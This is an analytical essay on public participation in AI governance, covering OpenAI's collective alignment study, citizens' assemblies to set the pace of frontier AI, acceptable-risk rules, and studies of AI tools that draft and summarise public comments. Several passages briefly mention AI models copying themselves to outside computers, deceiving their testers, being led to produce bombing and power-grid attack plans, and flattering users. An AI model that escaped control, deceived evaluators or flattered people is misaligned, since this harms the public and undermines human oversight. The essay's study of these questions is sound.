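The international group was far from typical of the public, with 52% working in or around AI, 52% living in Britain and about 65% male. Devine and colleagues defend this by saying they wanted a range of stakeholders, not a sample of the population. They are more critical of the fact that nobody had to decide anything at the end of the process. The results went to OpenAI, whereas Taiwan's parliament has traditionally made the decision at the end of vTaiwan's process.

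### Who kept the final decision?

OpenAI set up a team to build on the grants. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

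The 80% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. If the figure refers to pairs of answers, random guessing would have produced about 50%. OpenAI also acknowledges that it trained the ranking model on human preferences, so part of the agreement may come from that training rather than the Spec.

A researcher and an AI system turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant. It also warned that it would be less likely to change rules higher in its hierarchy, especially those at the top, which neither developers nor users can override. Lay people would therefore have the least influence over the rules that matter most for safety.

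OpenAI had a fair reason to be cautious. A participant who reads one request for a political message may see no harm in it, while the company has to consider what happens if someone makes the same request a million times. But OpenAI could have explained this to participants and asked them again.

| Exercise | What lay people did | What others decided |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Proposed principles and voted on them | Researchers set the cut-off and wording; Anthropic chose what to use in Claude |
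| Recursive Public, 2023 | Chose priorities and voted on them | OpenAI chose whether to act |
| Collective alignment, 2025 | Ranked answers to prompts OpenAI had selected | OpenAI chose which changes to make |

The companies have continued to ask people for their views. Landemore reports that in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, within a week, how they used AI and what they hoped for from it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company is still investing in collective alignment. But when OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values in October 2026, it said that it writes the document and sets the boundaries, developers control their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model subject to both (Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026)). This arrangement gives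 no role to people who don't use the model, though it may affect them too.

A month later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. None of the three public exercises had asked participants to decide how capable AI should become. Two asked only how a model should behave. Recursive Public let its international group raise any subject in AI governance, but asked only for their priorities.

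### An assembly to set the pace

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes that a global citizens' assembly set the pace of frontier AI development. It appeared in September 2026, days after Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development and Altman and Elon Musk had agreed. Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, think the companies can't slow down even if they want to, because each fears that its rivals won't. The American and Chinese governments fear the same of each other. American companies also use the race with China as their main argument against regulation at home.

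They compare this to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's stag hunt, in which a group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal, and then the others go hungry. All of them would prefer the stag, and a hunter settles for a hare only after losing faith in the others.

The following invented figures show how valuable each outcome might be to one company with one rival.

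| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

If the company thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Slowing down is better when *p* is more than two-thirds, so a company that is 80% sure its rival will slow down should slow down too. But if it has two such rivals, who decide independently, the chance that both slow down is only 64%, so it should race, and all the companies can end up racing even if none of them is reckless.

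Landemore and Tang conclude that the companies need reassurance more than coercion, and that reassuring them requires verification and a witness all sides can believe. The independent evaluators to whom Anthropic and OpenAI have given access could provide the verification. But the companies engage these evaluators and write the risk thresholds they apply, so rival companies have little reason to trust the results, and rival governments have even less. The witness would be an assembly drawn from all of humanity and independent of companies and governments.

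To set the pace, such an assembly would need to decide which test results should trigger a slowdown and learn from the evaluators whether companies had complied. It wouldn't need the power to punish anyone if Landemore and Tang are right about the stag hunt. Landemore has previously suggested stronger powers, proposing with the philosopher John Tasioulas that a citizens' assembly replace or join the appointed members of OpenAI's board (Democracy Without Borders). That would give lay people authority over OpenAI but not over its competitors.

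The weak point in the table is the 3 for racing ahead of a cautious rival. Landemore and Tang assume that a shared slowdown is worth more than a lead, because a lead might ruin everyone. A company that considers ruin unlikely might value the lead at 5. It would then do better by racing whatever its rival did, which is a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance that the rival would slow down would only confirm that it could take the lead. Whether the race is a stag hunt therefore depends partly on how dangerous the companies and governments believe AI to be. Experts disagree widely about that, and an assembly can't settle the question.

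It is also doubtful that rivals such as the United States and China would trust a panel of lay people as a witness. If organisers drew 100 people at random from the world's population, about 17 would come from China and 4 from the United States. Washington might suspect that the Chinese members couldn't speak freely, and Beijing might suspect whoever organised the event. Still, both might trust a large mixed group more than an evaluator under contract to one American company.

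### A citizens' track at the United Nations

Campaigners are pursuing a more modest version within the UN. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to feed into international AI governance. Connected by Data is its interim secretariat, and about 30 organisations support it, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and groups from India, Uganda and Senegal. The campaign published a white paper in July 2026, followed by recommendations for the next meeting of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In September it began designing a toolkit for communities to run their own assemblies.

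The campaign can draw on options that Connected by Data developed in 2024 through interviews and workshops. The Living Library lists five:

- a citizens' review of AI summits and scientific reports
- an independent global assembly
- local dialogues around the world that follow a common framework
- a large online process
- a body that commissions deliberation on AI from assemblies that already exist

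As an example of the last, Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) suggests paying a standing climate assembly to consider AI's environmental effects.

Having lay people review scientific reports looks like the most practical option for frontier AI. A citizens' assembly could read the annual report of the UN's scientific panel and say which risks people should not have to accept. Governments could disregard the answer, but they would receive it while discussing the same evidence.

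### What should an assembly decide?

In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) divides AI governance into four tasks. An assembly is well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will bear, but badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires specialists, speed and sometimes access to dangerous information. In an emergency, officials should act within limits that an assembly has already set, and an assembly can judge afterwards whether they did.

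An assembly of lay people could decide in advance how officials may respond if a model starts copying itself to outside computers, even though it couldn't help during the emergency itself. For example, it could decide that officials may disconnect a data centre for up to 48 hours without a court order, as long as hospitals keep their service, and that officials must publish their reasons within a month.

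This division is sensible, but it gives the assembly a smaller role than Landemore and Tang want. Someone must interpret test results as they arrive to know whether companies are keeping to an agreed pace. That work is closer to diagnosis than to deciding on values, so the assembly would have to rely on evaluators for it.

### Complexity, secrecy and speed

In *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy* (2021), the political theorist Jonathan Benson questions whether diversity helps much with complex problems. He challenges an argument in Landemore's earlier work that draws on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page. Hong and Page showed that a varied group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best individuals, because the best tend to think alike and get stuck in the same place, where someone with a different approach can make further progress.

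But the result depends on the assumption that everybody recognises a better answer when they see one. Benson objects that people often can't do this in politics, so the benefit of diversity shrinks as problems become more complex. An assembly that hears ten ways to stop a model from deceiving its testers benefits from the variety only if its members can tell which would work.

This objection is strong against letting an assembly choose technical safeguards, but weaker against asking it how much risk is acceptable, because an answer to that question can't be wrong in the way a measurement can. Diversity also helps with the question of acceptable risk because a nurse, a farmer and a bank clerk will think of different people whom a failure would hurt. Experts can't always tell which safeguard would work for a future model either, and many of them have similar training.

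Secrecy is a harder problem, because an assembly can't safely study how a model would help someone make a weapon. It could hear a summary that leaves out the method but says how likely success is and how many people might die, and a few members with security clearance could check that the summary was fair. But this weakens the case for using the assembly as a witness. If China's government wouldn't believe an American evaluator's report, it has little reason to believe 100 people who have read a summary of it.

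Speed is a problem, because a global assembly could take a year or more to organise while AI advances quickly. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) cites METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace. It also cites an official test in which investigators got four chatbots to produce workable plans for a bombing and a power grid attack in under 12 hours each.

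In August, Landemore replied with a proposal to work at three speeds. AI chatbots would first consult people around the world and produce a draft constitution within months. People would then discuss the draft with each other online, and local and national assemblies would follow, ending in a global assembly that could change or replace it. She concedes that the people who answered the chatbots might be unrepresentative, and that the models' own values could distort their summary of the answers. The companies would also have a conflict of interest, since they would be collecting the public's views on how to restrain them.

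Xiyue's approach seems to handle the speed of AI development better. A limit on acceptable risk can outlast the models it applies to, so an assembly doesn't have to keep up with each release. It would have to meet again if the risks people were being asked to accept changed, for example because of a new kind of harm.

### Briefings, and results that nobody has to follow

The less participants know at the start, the more they depend on whoever briefs them. This is a danger for the council proposed in Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, in which 100 representative Americans would serve for two years and choose three constitutions for AI models. They would first spend three months learning about AI from material by government and industry experts, which a federal testing centre would probably help to vet. The members would end up far better informed than people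 at a weekend forum, but they would have learned to see AI largely as the industry and the government see it.

The usual protection is to invite experts who disagree, as deliberative polls do. For frontier AI, the organisers would also need people outside the companies who know enough to contradict them, and there aren't many. The new evaluators could help if the companies let them testify. An assembly could also spend part of its budget on an expert of its own choice, even one the companies would rather it not hear.

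Governments may ignore the result. Kornbluh reports that President Trump, speaking in China, said the United States opposes "anything to control" AI. Landemore answers that a global constitution would work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has gained influence over decades even though no court can enforce it. Countries that refused could lose access to joint safety research, chips and computing power.

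The comparison is fair, but frontier AI may not allow decades. The threat of exclusion matters most for the United States, which is setting the pace, but it is weakest there because American companies design most of the advanced chips that others would withhold. It might work on a smaller country that needs those chips.

An assembly's lack of power matters less if the AI race is a stag hunt. The assembly can still be useful as a witness, because each side changes its own behaviour once it believes the other will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, an assembly that everyone can ignore would achieve very little.

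Another difficulty is that an assembly disbands when its work is done. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on random selection and deliberation, and should pay more attention to lasting publics. British creators forced their government to retreat on copyright partly because their organisations outlasted the consultation. A global assembly would need similar organisations as allies in the countries that build frontier AI.

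### An acceptable chance of harm

Altman has said that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, replies that nobody elected him to make that choice. She cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards are in place. But Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls indicate only broadly what the public would think of particular proposals. This poll doesn't measure how safe respondents think a model would have to be for the pause to end.

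An assembly of lay people could say how much risk from an AI model is acceptable. In a hypothetical case, a company wants to release a model that might help criminals black out a large city. Specialists estimate the chance of this at 1 in 1,000 per year, but think it could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The lay participants hear what a long blackout does to hospitals and water supplies, and what the model could do for medicine and business. They decide they would accept a chance of up to 1 in 500 per year.

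That doesn't yet decide whether the company can release the model. The participants also have to say who must prove what.

| Rule | Test | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator must prove that the model is too dangerous | Is even the lowest estimate above 1 in 500? | Release: the lowest is 1 in 10,000 |
| Officials go by the middle estimate | Is it above 1 in 500? | Release: it is 1 in 1,000 |
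| The company must prove that the model is safe enough | Is even the highest estimate below 1 in 500? | No release yet: the highest is 1 in 100 |

The specialists' figures and the limit are the same in every row. Only the burden of proof differs, and people can choose it without any knowledge of computing. The choice also affects the company's incentive to test further. Under the last rule, it has a reason to pay for more testing, because it could release the model if the highest estimate fell to 1 in 600. Under the first rule, it benefits from uncertainty about the risk.

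In practice the specialists' work and the participants' would overlap, for example when combining estimates from experts who disagree. If three experts put the yearly chance at zero, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, the middle estimate is 1 in 1,000, which is within the limit, but the average is about 1 in 30, far above it. Statisticians can explain the difference, but choosing between the two means deciding how much weight to give a lone pessimist, and lay participants have a claim to a say in that.

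The limit, in turn, depends on facts. A chance of 1 in 500 per year may sound small for one model. But if ten such models are in use for ten years, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one blackout is about 18%. Participants who thought they were accepting a remote possibility would have accepted a much larger risk. A specialist has to explain this before they choose, and her wording may affect their choice.

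Somebody also has to choose which harms to consider. A blackout is easy to picture, and specialists can roughly estimate it. But they might leave out the gradual loss of human control over important decisions because they can't put a number on it. The participants would then never set a limit for it, so they should be able to add harms to the list, even ones that the specialists can't yet measure.

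Estimates of the worst risks may be too uncertain for a limit on acceptable risk to help much. If experts can say only that the chance of catastrophe lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 10, almost any limit will fall inside that range. The decision then depends entirely on who bears the burden of proof, and lay people can debate who should bear it without first learning how a model works.

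## Do AI tools help less expert people be heard?

AI tools make it easier for people to write to their government, and they improve the comments of people with little education about as much as anyone else's. There is less evidence that they help people understand a policy or get what they ask for. Officials also use AI to read the comments, which creates new ways for arguments to be overlooked. Some researchers want to let an AI agent join a discussion on a person's behalf.

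### Writing the comment

In *Whose voice counts? The role of large language models in public commenting*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) asked people to write mock comments on a policy proposal, some with help from a language model and others alone. Whatever their education, people found writing easier with the model, and their comments got higher ratings from reviewers.

But people who used the model didn't report understanding the policy any better. Arsenault and Kreps wrote in their summary of the study that education remained the strongest predictor of understanding. People rated their own understanding rather than taking a test. Someone who sends an argument they don't understand will struggle to defend it at a hearing.

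No educational group gained more than another, so the tool didn't close the gap in quality. Arsenault and Kreps argue that the improvement may still matter most to less educated people, because it could lift their comments over the threshold at which officials take them seriously. Suppose officials take seriously only comments that score at least 6 out of 10, and that graduates' comments typically score 7 and other people's 5. If AI adds 1.5 points to both, the gap is still 2 points, but both groups' comments are taken seriously. This works only if the threshold stays the same, and officials who receive only fluent comments may start to look for something other than fluency.

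Something like this seems to have happened on the petition website Change.org, which added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. The United States, Britain and Canada had full access ten weeks before Australia did. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) uses this gap to compare trends in countries with and without the tool. The typical petition, previously 110 words long, grew by about 55 words. Its vocabulary became more varied, and its reading level rose by about one and a half school grades. Petitions also became more alike. Their titles used "stop" and "let" less often, and words such as "implement" and "establish" more often.

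People who rated a sample of the petitions found that those from writers with access to the tool were more persuasive and better written. But the share that reached ten signatures fell by 4.65 percentage points, and the share that drew a comment within 30 days did not change significantly. Before the tool was introduced, well-written petitions tended to do better. Afterwards, good writing predicted success only weakly, or even predicted failure. Perhaps good writing had been a sign that the petitioner cared enough to make an effort, until a machine could produce it.

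Better writing might achieve more in a rulemaking than in a petition, because an agency making a binding rule has to answer significant points, while petition signers can ignore any of them. But Corpus and colleagues also found that the number of people starting petitions didn't rise. If difficulty with writing had been stopping many people, a tool that writes a draft in seconds should have led some of them to start one.

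### What the chatbot suggests

Many people will ask a chatbot what to say as well as how to say it. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) tested what kind of advice these people would get. They collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 American agencies between 2016 and 2026, then gave proposed rules to language models and asked how the rules should change. Only 18 to 30% of the models' feedback matched points that commenters had made. The models criticised proposals in general terms, with few of the citations and personal experiences that people provide.

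Most of the models also had more claims in common with government bodies (up to 68%) than with other commenters, and the fewest with labour unions (as little as 26%). Telling a model to answer as a particular kind of person didn't remove this skew. A warehouse worker who asks a chatbot what to say about a rule on workplace monitoring may therefore get an argument that her union wouldn't make.

This test is a little harsh, because it would count a good point that no human had thought of as a mismatch, and the models had no real person's experience to work from. The worker would probably do better to first describe what the monitoring system did to her, and then ask the chatbot which part of the proposed rule her experience concerns. That would be an inexpensive form of the technical assistance that Holm and Goodwin want agencies to offer.

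Help with drafting could be useful, because agencies sometimes borrow commenters' words. Spangher and colleagues matched comments to the parts of rules that agencies had changed. An AI model judged that the agency had used the commenter's wording in 11% of cases, and in 26% of cases for newly added parts. The model may have made mistakes, and an agency and a commenter may both have copied a phrase from the same law, but it would be surprising if none of the borrowing were real.

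### The street vendor and the financial analyst

At least seven US agencies report using AI to help analyse comments. The Justice Department's Docketscope, for example, groups comments by topic and picks out arguments that the law requires an agency to consider. Outside researchers can't test Docketscope, so *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others* (Kim, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight general-purpose models that agencies can buy.

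The researchers took 182 real comments, removed anything that identified the writer, and added an invented name and job at the beginning. The same comment might be attributed to Mary Miller, a financial analyst, or to Hung Nguyen, a street vendor. With 16 names and two jobs, each comment had 32 supposed authors. The models produced more than 106,000 summaries.

Only the writer's job made a consistent difference. When the writer was a street vendor, the summary kept about 1% less of the comment's meaning, used language 0.7 school grades simpler and had a slightly more positive tone. The writer's gender had no effect, and the effects of race were inconsistent and seemed to depend on particular names. The effect of the writer's job varied in size with the company that made the model, and the government's security certification for such products doesn't check for it.

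These effects are small, and the job titles may account for part of them. The reading-level formula counts syllables per word, and "financial analyst" has six syllables while "street vendor" has three. Using "street vendor" instead of "financial analyst" once in a 100-word summary therefore lowers its level by about 0.35 grades, half of the difference. Mentioning a street vendor may also make a summary of a comment on pollution look less similar to the original, even if it keeps the whole argument. Kim and colleagues found the same gap for every name they tried, which fits this explanation and prejudice equally well. Deleting the job titles from the summaries before scoring them would help separate the two explanations.

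Their other results are encouraging for people who write badly. Adding at least two spelling and grammar mistakes per 100 words hardly changed the summaries, whereas models summarised well-argued comments more faithfully. The gap between the two jobs also seemed widest for the weakest comments, though Kim and colleagues call this finding exploratory. If it is right, a writing tool that strengthens a street vendor's argument would also make the summary of it more faithful.

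All the comments concerned environmental rules, on which neither job gives anyone special knowledge. An agency could remove names and jobs from such comments before giving them to the model. That would be a bad idea in a consultation on AI and copyright, where an illustrator's job is part of her evidence. Removing these details is also difficult, because the automatic removal in this study made so many mistakes that the researchers had to check every comment by hand.

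### Which themes does an official see?

Summarising one comment is easier than describing thousands. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 1,260 comments on what food shops must stock if they accept federal food assistance. All four could tell supporters from opponents, with average accuracy between 93% and 96%. But when the researchers asked for each comment's main argument, one model sorted the comments into about 137 themes and another into about 237. The models' lists of themes overlapped very little, partly because they used different words for the same idea.

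The choice of model can therefore affect which arguments officials notice, even if every model passes the usual accuracy test. Giving the models a fixed list of 17 categories made their labels agree more, but Najera and colleagues think the list hid the disagreement rather than resolving it. A comment that makes three arguments still has to go into one category. One person labelled 40 of the comments and then revised her labels after seeing the models' labels, often arriving at descriptions that no model had produced.

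*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* reports a larger test, in which 3,000 people gave their opinions on ten questions and 4,500 people judged summaries of such opinions. The researchers trained a program on these judgments to rate summaries as those people would, then used it to assess 18 models. The models persistently underrepresented minority positions.

### Canada's consultation

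Canada has used AI in this way on its own AI policy. In October 2025, its industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), held a 30-day consultation on a new national AI strategy, in which 11,383 people gave more than 64,600 answers to 26 questions. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026), four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, identified common themes in the answers, and people then checked and refined the results. The ministry says this was months faster than traditional methods and produced "thorough, unbiased reporting".

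The speed is useful because a summary can't help if it arrives after the decision. The claim of being "unbiased" is harder to check. According to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, the ministry aimed for its system to categorise at least 90% of answers correctly, but didn't publish the instructions it gave the models or explain how it measured success. The report also contains no figures for how many people held each view.

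BetaKit tried to supply figures by counting keywords. It found words about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%, and concluded that Canadians were about equally concerned with both. A keyword count can't show that, because someone who writes that ethics rules would ruin Canadian companies also uses the word "ethics". The count is still a start, and the government could have published better figures itself.

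AI didn't cause all of the consultation's problems. BetaKit's *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start* reports that more than 150 individuals and organisations had already signed an open letter asking for more time and a rewritten survey. Teresa Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, points out that short deadlines favour people with time and resources. Even good models couldn't summarise the views of people who missed the deadline.

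The ministry also used the same AI system to analyse 32 reports by members of a task force it had appointed. Michael Geist (2026), a law professor, found the reports candid and practical, but thought the government's summary "smooths over urgency" and presents hard choices as balanced ones. If he is right, these advisers were treated the same as everyone else despite their expertise.

### How the audit works

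In *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, Mahajan (2026) checked how well the official summary represented the people who answered. He analysed 2,496 responses on education and 2,757 on public trust, two of the eight topics. He describes these as 5,253 respondents, but 2,392 people answered on both topics, so the audit covers 2,861 people, or about a quarter of those who took part.

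The official summary of each topic is six sentences long. An AI model turns each sentence, and each person's response, into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Mahajan compares a response with all six sentences and keeps the best match:

coverage score = highest similarity between the response and any of the six sentences

A response with similarities of 0.20, 0.35, 0.61, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.41 has a coverage score of 0.61, the highest of the six. The average score was 0.51 for education and 0.53 for trust. Mahajan counts a response as "excluded" if its score is more than one standard deviation below the average for its topic, so the cut-offs are 0.39 for education and 0.42 for trust.

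By this measure the summaries excluded 16.9% of the responses on education and 15.3% of those on trust. He also used a computer to group responses with similar content, and found that the share excluded varied widely between groups. In the group he labels "Distrust in technology and oversight", it was 88.1%. He concludes that the process created a "manufactured consensus" by leaving out dissent.

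### Testing the audit

The overall rates are almost useless for judging the quality of the summaries, because they mostly depend on where the cut-off is. In any bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of values are more than one standard deviation below the average. If the ministry had rewritten its summary so that every response scored 0.1 higher, the average and the cut-off would both have risen by 0.1, and the summary would still have "excluded" 16.9% of the education responses. When Mahajan moved the cut-off to half a standard deviation below the average, the education rate became 31.8%, and at two standard deviations it was 1.6%, compared with about 31% and 2% for a bell curve.

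The differences between clusters are more informative, because nothing in the method forces the low scores to come from the same people.

| Topic | Cluster, as Mahajan labels it | Responses | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Critique of educational technology implementation | 173 | 78.6% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40.3% |
| Education | Holistic education and community engagement | 304 | 34.5% |
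| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Education | Workforce skills for digital economy | 335 | 0.0% |
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
| Trust | Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
| Trust | Rejection of AI and its implications | 321 | 33.0% |
| Trust | Scepticism towards AI trustworthiness | 415 | at most 2.4% |
| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.0% |

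The 2.4% figure comes from subtraction. The summary excluded 422 responses on trust, and about 412 of them came from the clusters with published rates. Even if the other ten or so all came from this group of sceptics, they would make up only 2.4% of that group.

The two worst-covered clusters are both critical of AI or of those in charge of it, which supports Mahajan's conclusion. But two large groups of sceptics were covered almost completely, so the summaries didn't leave out dissent in general. The summaries may have covered sceptics who raised familiar problems such as bias and privacy, but missed people who rejected the idea of promoting AI. Carvão and colleagues' model had similar trouble with the Americans who fitted none of its six worldviews.

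The cluster on transparency and regulation doesn't fit either account. The official summary of the trust topic begins, "Public trust in AI hinges on transparency, accountability and robust governance." That sentence seems to cover the group labelled "Trust through transparency and regulation", yet half the group was scored as not covered. Either the score misses obvious matches, or the label, which an AI model chose after reading ten responses, describes the group badly. Both possibilities also cast some doubt on the 88.1%.

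Mahajan also drew six responses at random, treated them as the summary, and repeated this 2,000 times. On average, the random responses covered people better than the official summaries did, by 0.565 to 0.514 on education and 0.579 to 0.533 on trust. This comparison is fairer than the exclusion rate, because a better summary would do better on it. But the random responses have an advantage in style, because one annoyed parent writes more like another than like a civil servant, even one who has reported the complaint accurately. The official summaries were also only about two standard deviations below the random average, so around 2 in 100 random draws would probably have done as badly, whereas Mahajan reports fewer than 1 in 1,000.

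He also found that the summaries contained only 13 to 18% of the concepts people had raised, and called this "inconsistent with good-faith compression". That is too harsh, because even someone writing in good faith would have to leave out most of the more than 2,000 phrases to fit a summary into six sentences.

One of his examples is more persuasive than the scores. The ministry reported that people wanted critical thinking "emphasized over narrow technical training", but in the responses closest to that sentence, people wanted the humanities and critical thinking to replace training in AI. An official who read only the summary would think these people supported the policy with a different emphasis, when they opposed it.

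Mahajan concedes that a low score is a reason to investigate, not proof of exclusion. If someone writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession and the summary mentions "concerns about job displacement", the score will be mediocre even though the summary includes the point in a milder form. He also didn't include the official report's separate section on overall considerations, where the ministry wrote that people were divided between optimism and scepticism, and listed worries about the environment, jobs and a lack of accountability.

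The audit also can't show that AI was responsible. People checked the models' work and used it in drafting the report, and there is no summary written entirely by people for comparison. Civil servants also toned down angry letters long before they had language models. The best next step would be to give the summary to some of the 193 people in the most distrustful cluster and ask whether it represents them.

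Short responses had lower coverage scores than long ones, and assertive responses scored slightly higher than others. A respondent who used a chatbot to turn two blunt lines into a page of assertive prose might therefore be better represented. But her comment would also sound more like everyone else's, and the ministry would learn less about what annoyed her.

### Sending an agent instead

An AI agent could save people from having to write at all. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested agents that interview a person and then argue for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, suggest that agents could represent people in many more discussions than people have time to join, including some that are technical or involve confidential information.

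In the study, 746 Americans each helped divide a budget between four priorities on an AI safety topic, such as limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. Everyone tried three methods, in random order and on a different topic each time, and rated their satisfaction with each method out of 10.

| Method | What the person did | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Argued with four AI agents playing other people | 7.6 |
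| Agent | Gave an interview, then an agent argued for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview, then one AI model decided the budget | 6.1 |

People preferred to speak for themselves, but they would rather have an agent do it than leave everything to a single AI. They rated the agent process and direct discussion about equally fair. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure comes from a longer questionnaire. On the ratings in the table, agents closed about half of the gap (0.8 of 1.5 points).

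None of the methods involved a discussion with other people, so participants hadn't tried one when Anthis and colleagues asked them to compare it with an agent. Opinion was evenly split. Some found arguing with machines hard work. One said keeping up with "the AI bots" was difficult, and another felt their agent "was steamrolled".

People can be satisfied with a result they didn't influence, so Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions between agents representing simulated people. They measured how close each final budget was to what each simulated person had wanted. Simulated people got more of what they wanted if they told their agents to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on a particular company's model. Whether an agent argued from logic or from personal stories made no significant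 difference.

This last result is good news for people who argue from experience. The others give an advantage to people who know how to instruct an agent. Someone who politely asks for a fair compromise could lose to a lobbyist who has told his agent to write 100 words every time and concede nothing. Four in five participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation. Limiting message length and randomizing the speaking order would remove two of the advantages, but it is harder to stop agents from being stubborn.

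An agent also depends on what the person tells it. Someone who knows little about a subject may say little in the interview, and the agent will have to fill the gaps with ideas from a model. In Spangher and colleagues' tests, models' ideas were closer to the government's than to a union's. Anthis and colleagues didn't test whether agents help people who know little about AI more than people who know a lot. The people who liked all three methods most tended to already use AI.

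### Can ten minutes with a chatbot replace a weekend?

People who use an agent don't have to take part in the discussion, but they lose the chance to hear a good argument and change their minds. In the budget study, people changed their preferred budgets slightly less when an agent spoke for them than when they took part directly (13.9 percentage points compared with 15.4).

A chatbot could instead help people think a subject through before they send their views. Deliberative polls do this too, but they take a day or a weekend, and most people decline to attend. Hewitt and colleagues tested a much shorter method on 4,088 Americans. Participants discussed a set of policy proposals with one of six chatbots for about ten minutes on average, while a control group talked to a chatbot about travel. The 65 proposals came from earlier deliberative polls.

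About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. Their average opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, but the control group's did not. The six chatbots had similar effects, even though people found some much more enjoyable and convincing than others.

Unlike the deliberative polls, the chatbots didn't bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more than a neighbour with opposing views would. The chatbots may have shifted opinions in similar ways to the polls because the models had learned from published accounts of those polls, which took place between 2019 and 2023. The experiment also didn't measure knowledge, so it doesn't show that anyone understood the proposals better afterwards.

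For someone who can't spend a weekend at a citizens' assembly, ten minutes with a chatbot is probably better than nothing. But that would be a poor reason for a government to cancel the assembly, where people also learn how a policy would affect someone unlike themselves.

### Which gaps narrow, and which move

AI tools most clearly narrow the gap in the ability to write a presentable comment. Even there, less educated people gain only about as much as everyone else. Trade associations can use the same tools, and they also have lawyers who know which line of a proposed rule to attack and can tell when a draft is wrong.

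AI can help less expert people more than others when it supplies the knowledge they lack. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) studied a model that recommends parties to voters based on their policy views. The predicted gain in agreement between voter and party was 32% larger for people with the least education than for those with the most, and 43% larger for those least interested in politics than for those most interested. Educated and interested voters already knew where the parties stood, so they had less to learn.

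The equivalent for rulemaking would be a tool that alerts people to proposals that affect them and shows them the deadline and which sentence to object to. This civic knowledge seems to matter more than polished prose. Neither the Change.org tool nor the one Arsenault and Kreps tested was designed to provide it.

When AI tools read comments or represent people, the advantage moves to people with different skills. A commenter who once needed to impress an official may now need to write in a way that a model summarises well, or know how to instruct an agent. These are new forms of AI literacy, and there is no reason to expect them to be more evenly spread than the old ones. Power also moves to whoever chooses the model, the categories and the length of the summary. The public is seldom consulted on these choices, even though they can matter more than any single comment.

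Outsiders can check such decisions only if they can see what people wrote. Canada published the responses to its consultation, which allowed BetaKit and Mahajan to compare them with the official account. With little effort, it could also publish the instructions it gave the models and how many people raised each theme, and let respondents look up which themes, if any, included their own answer.
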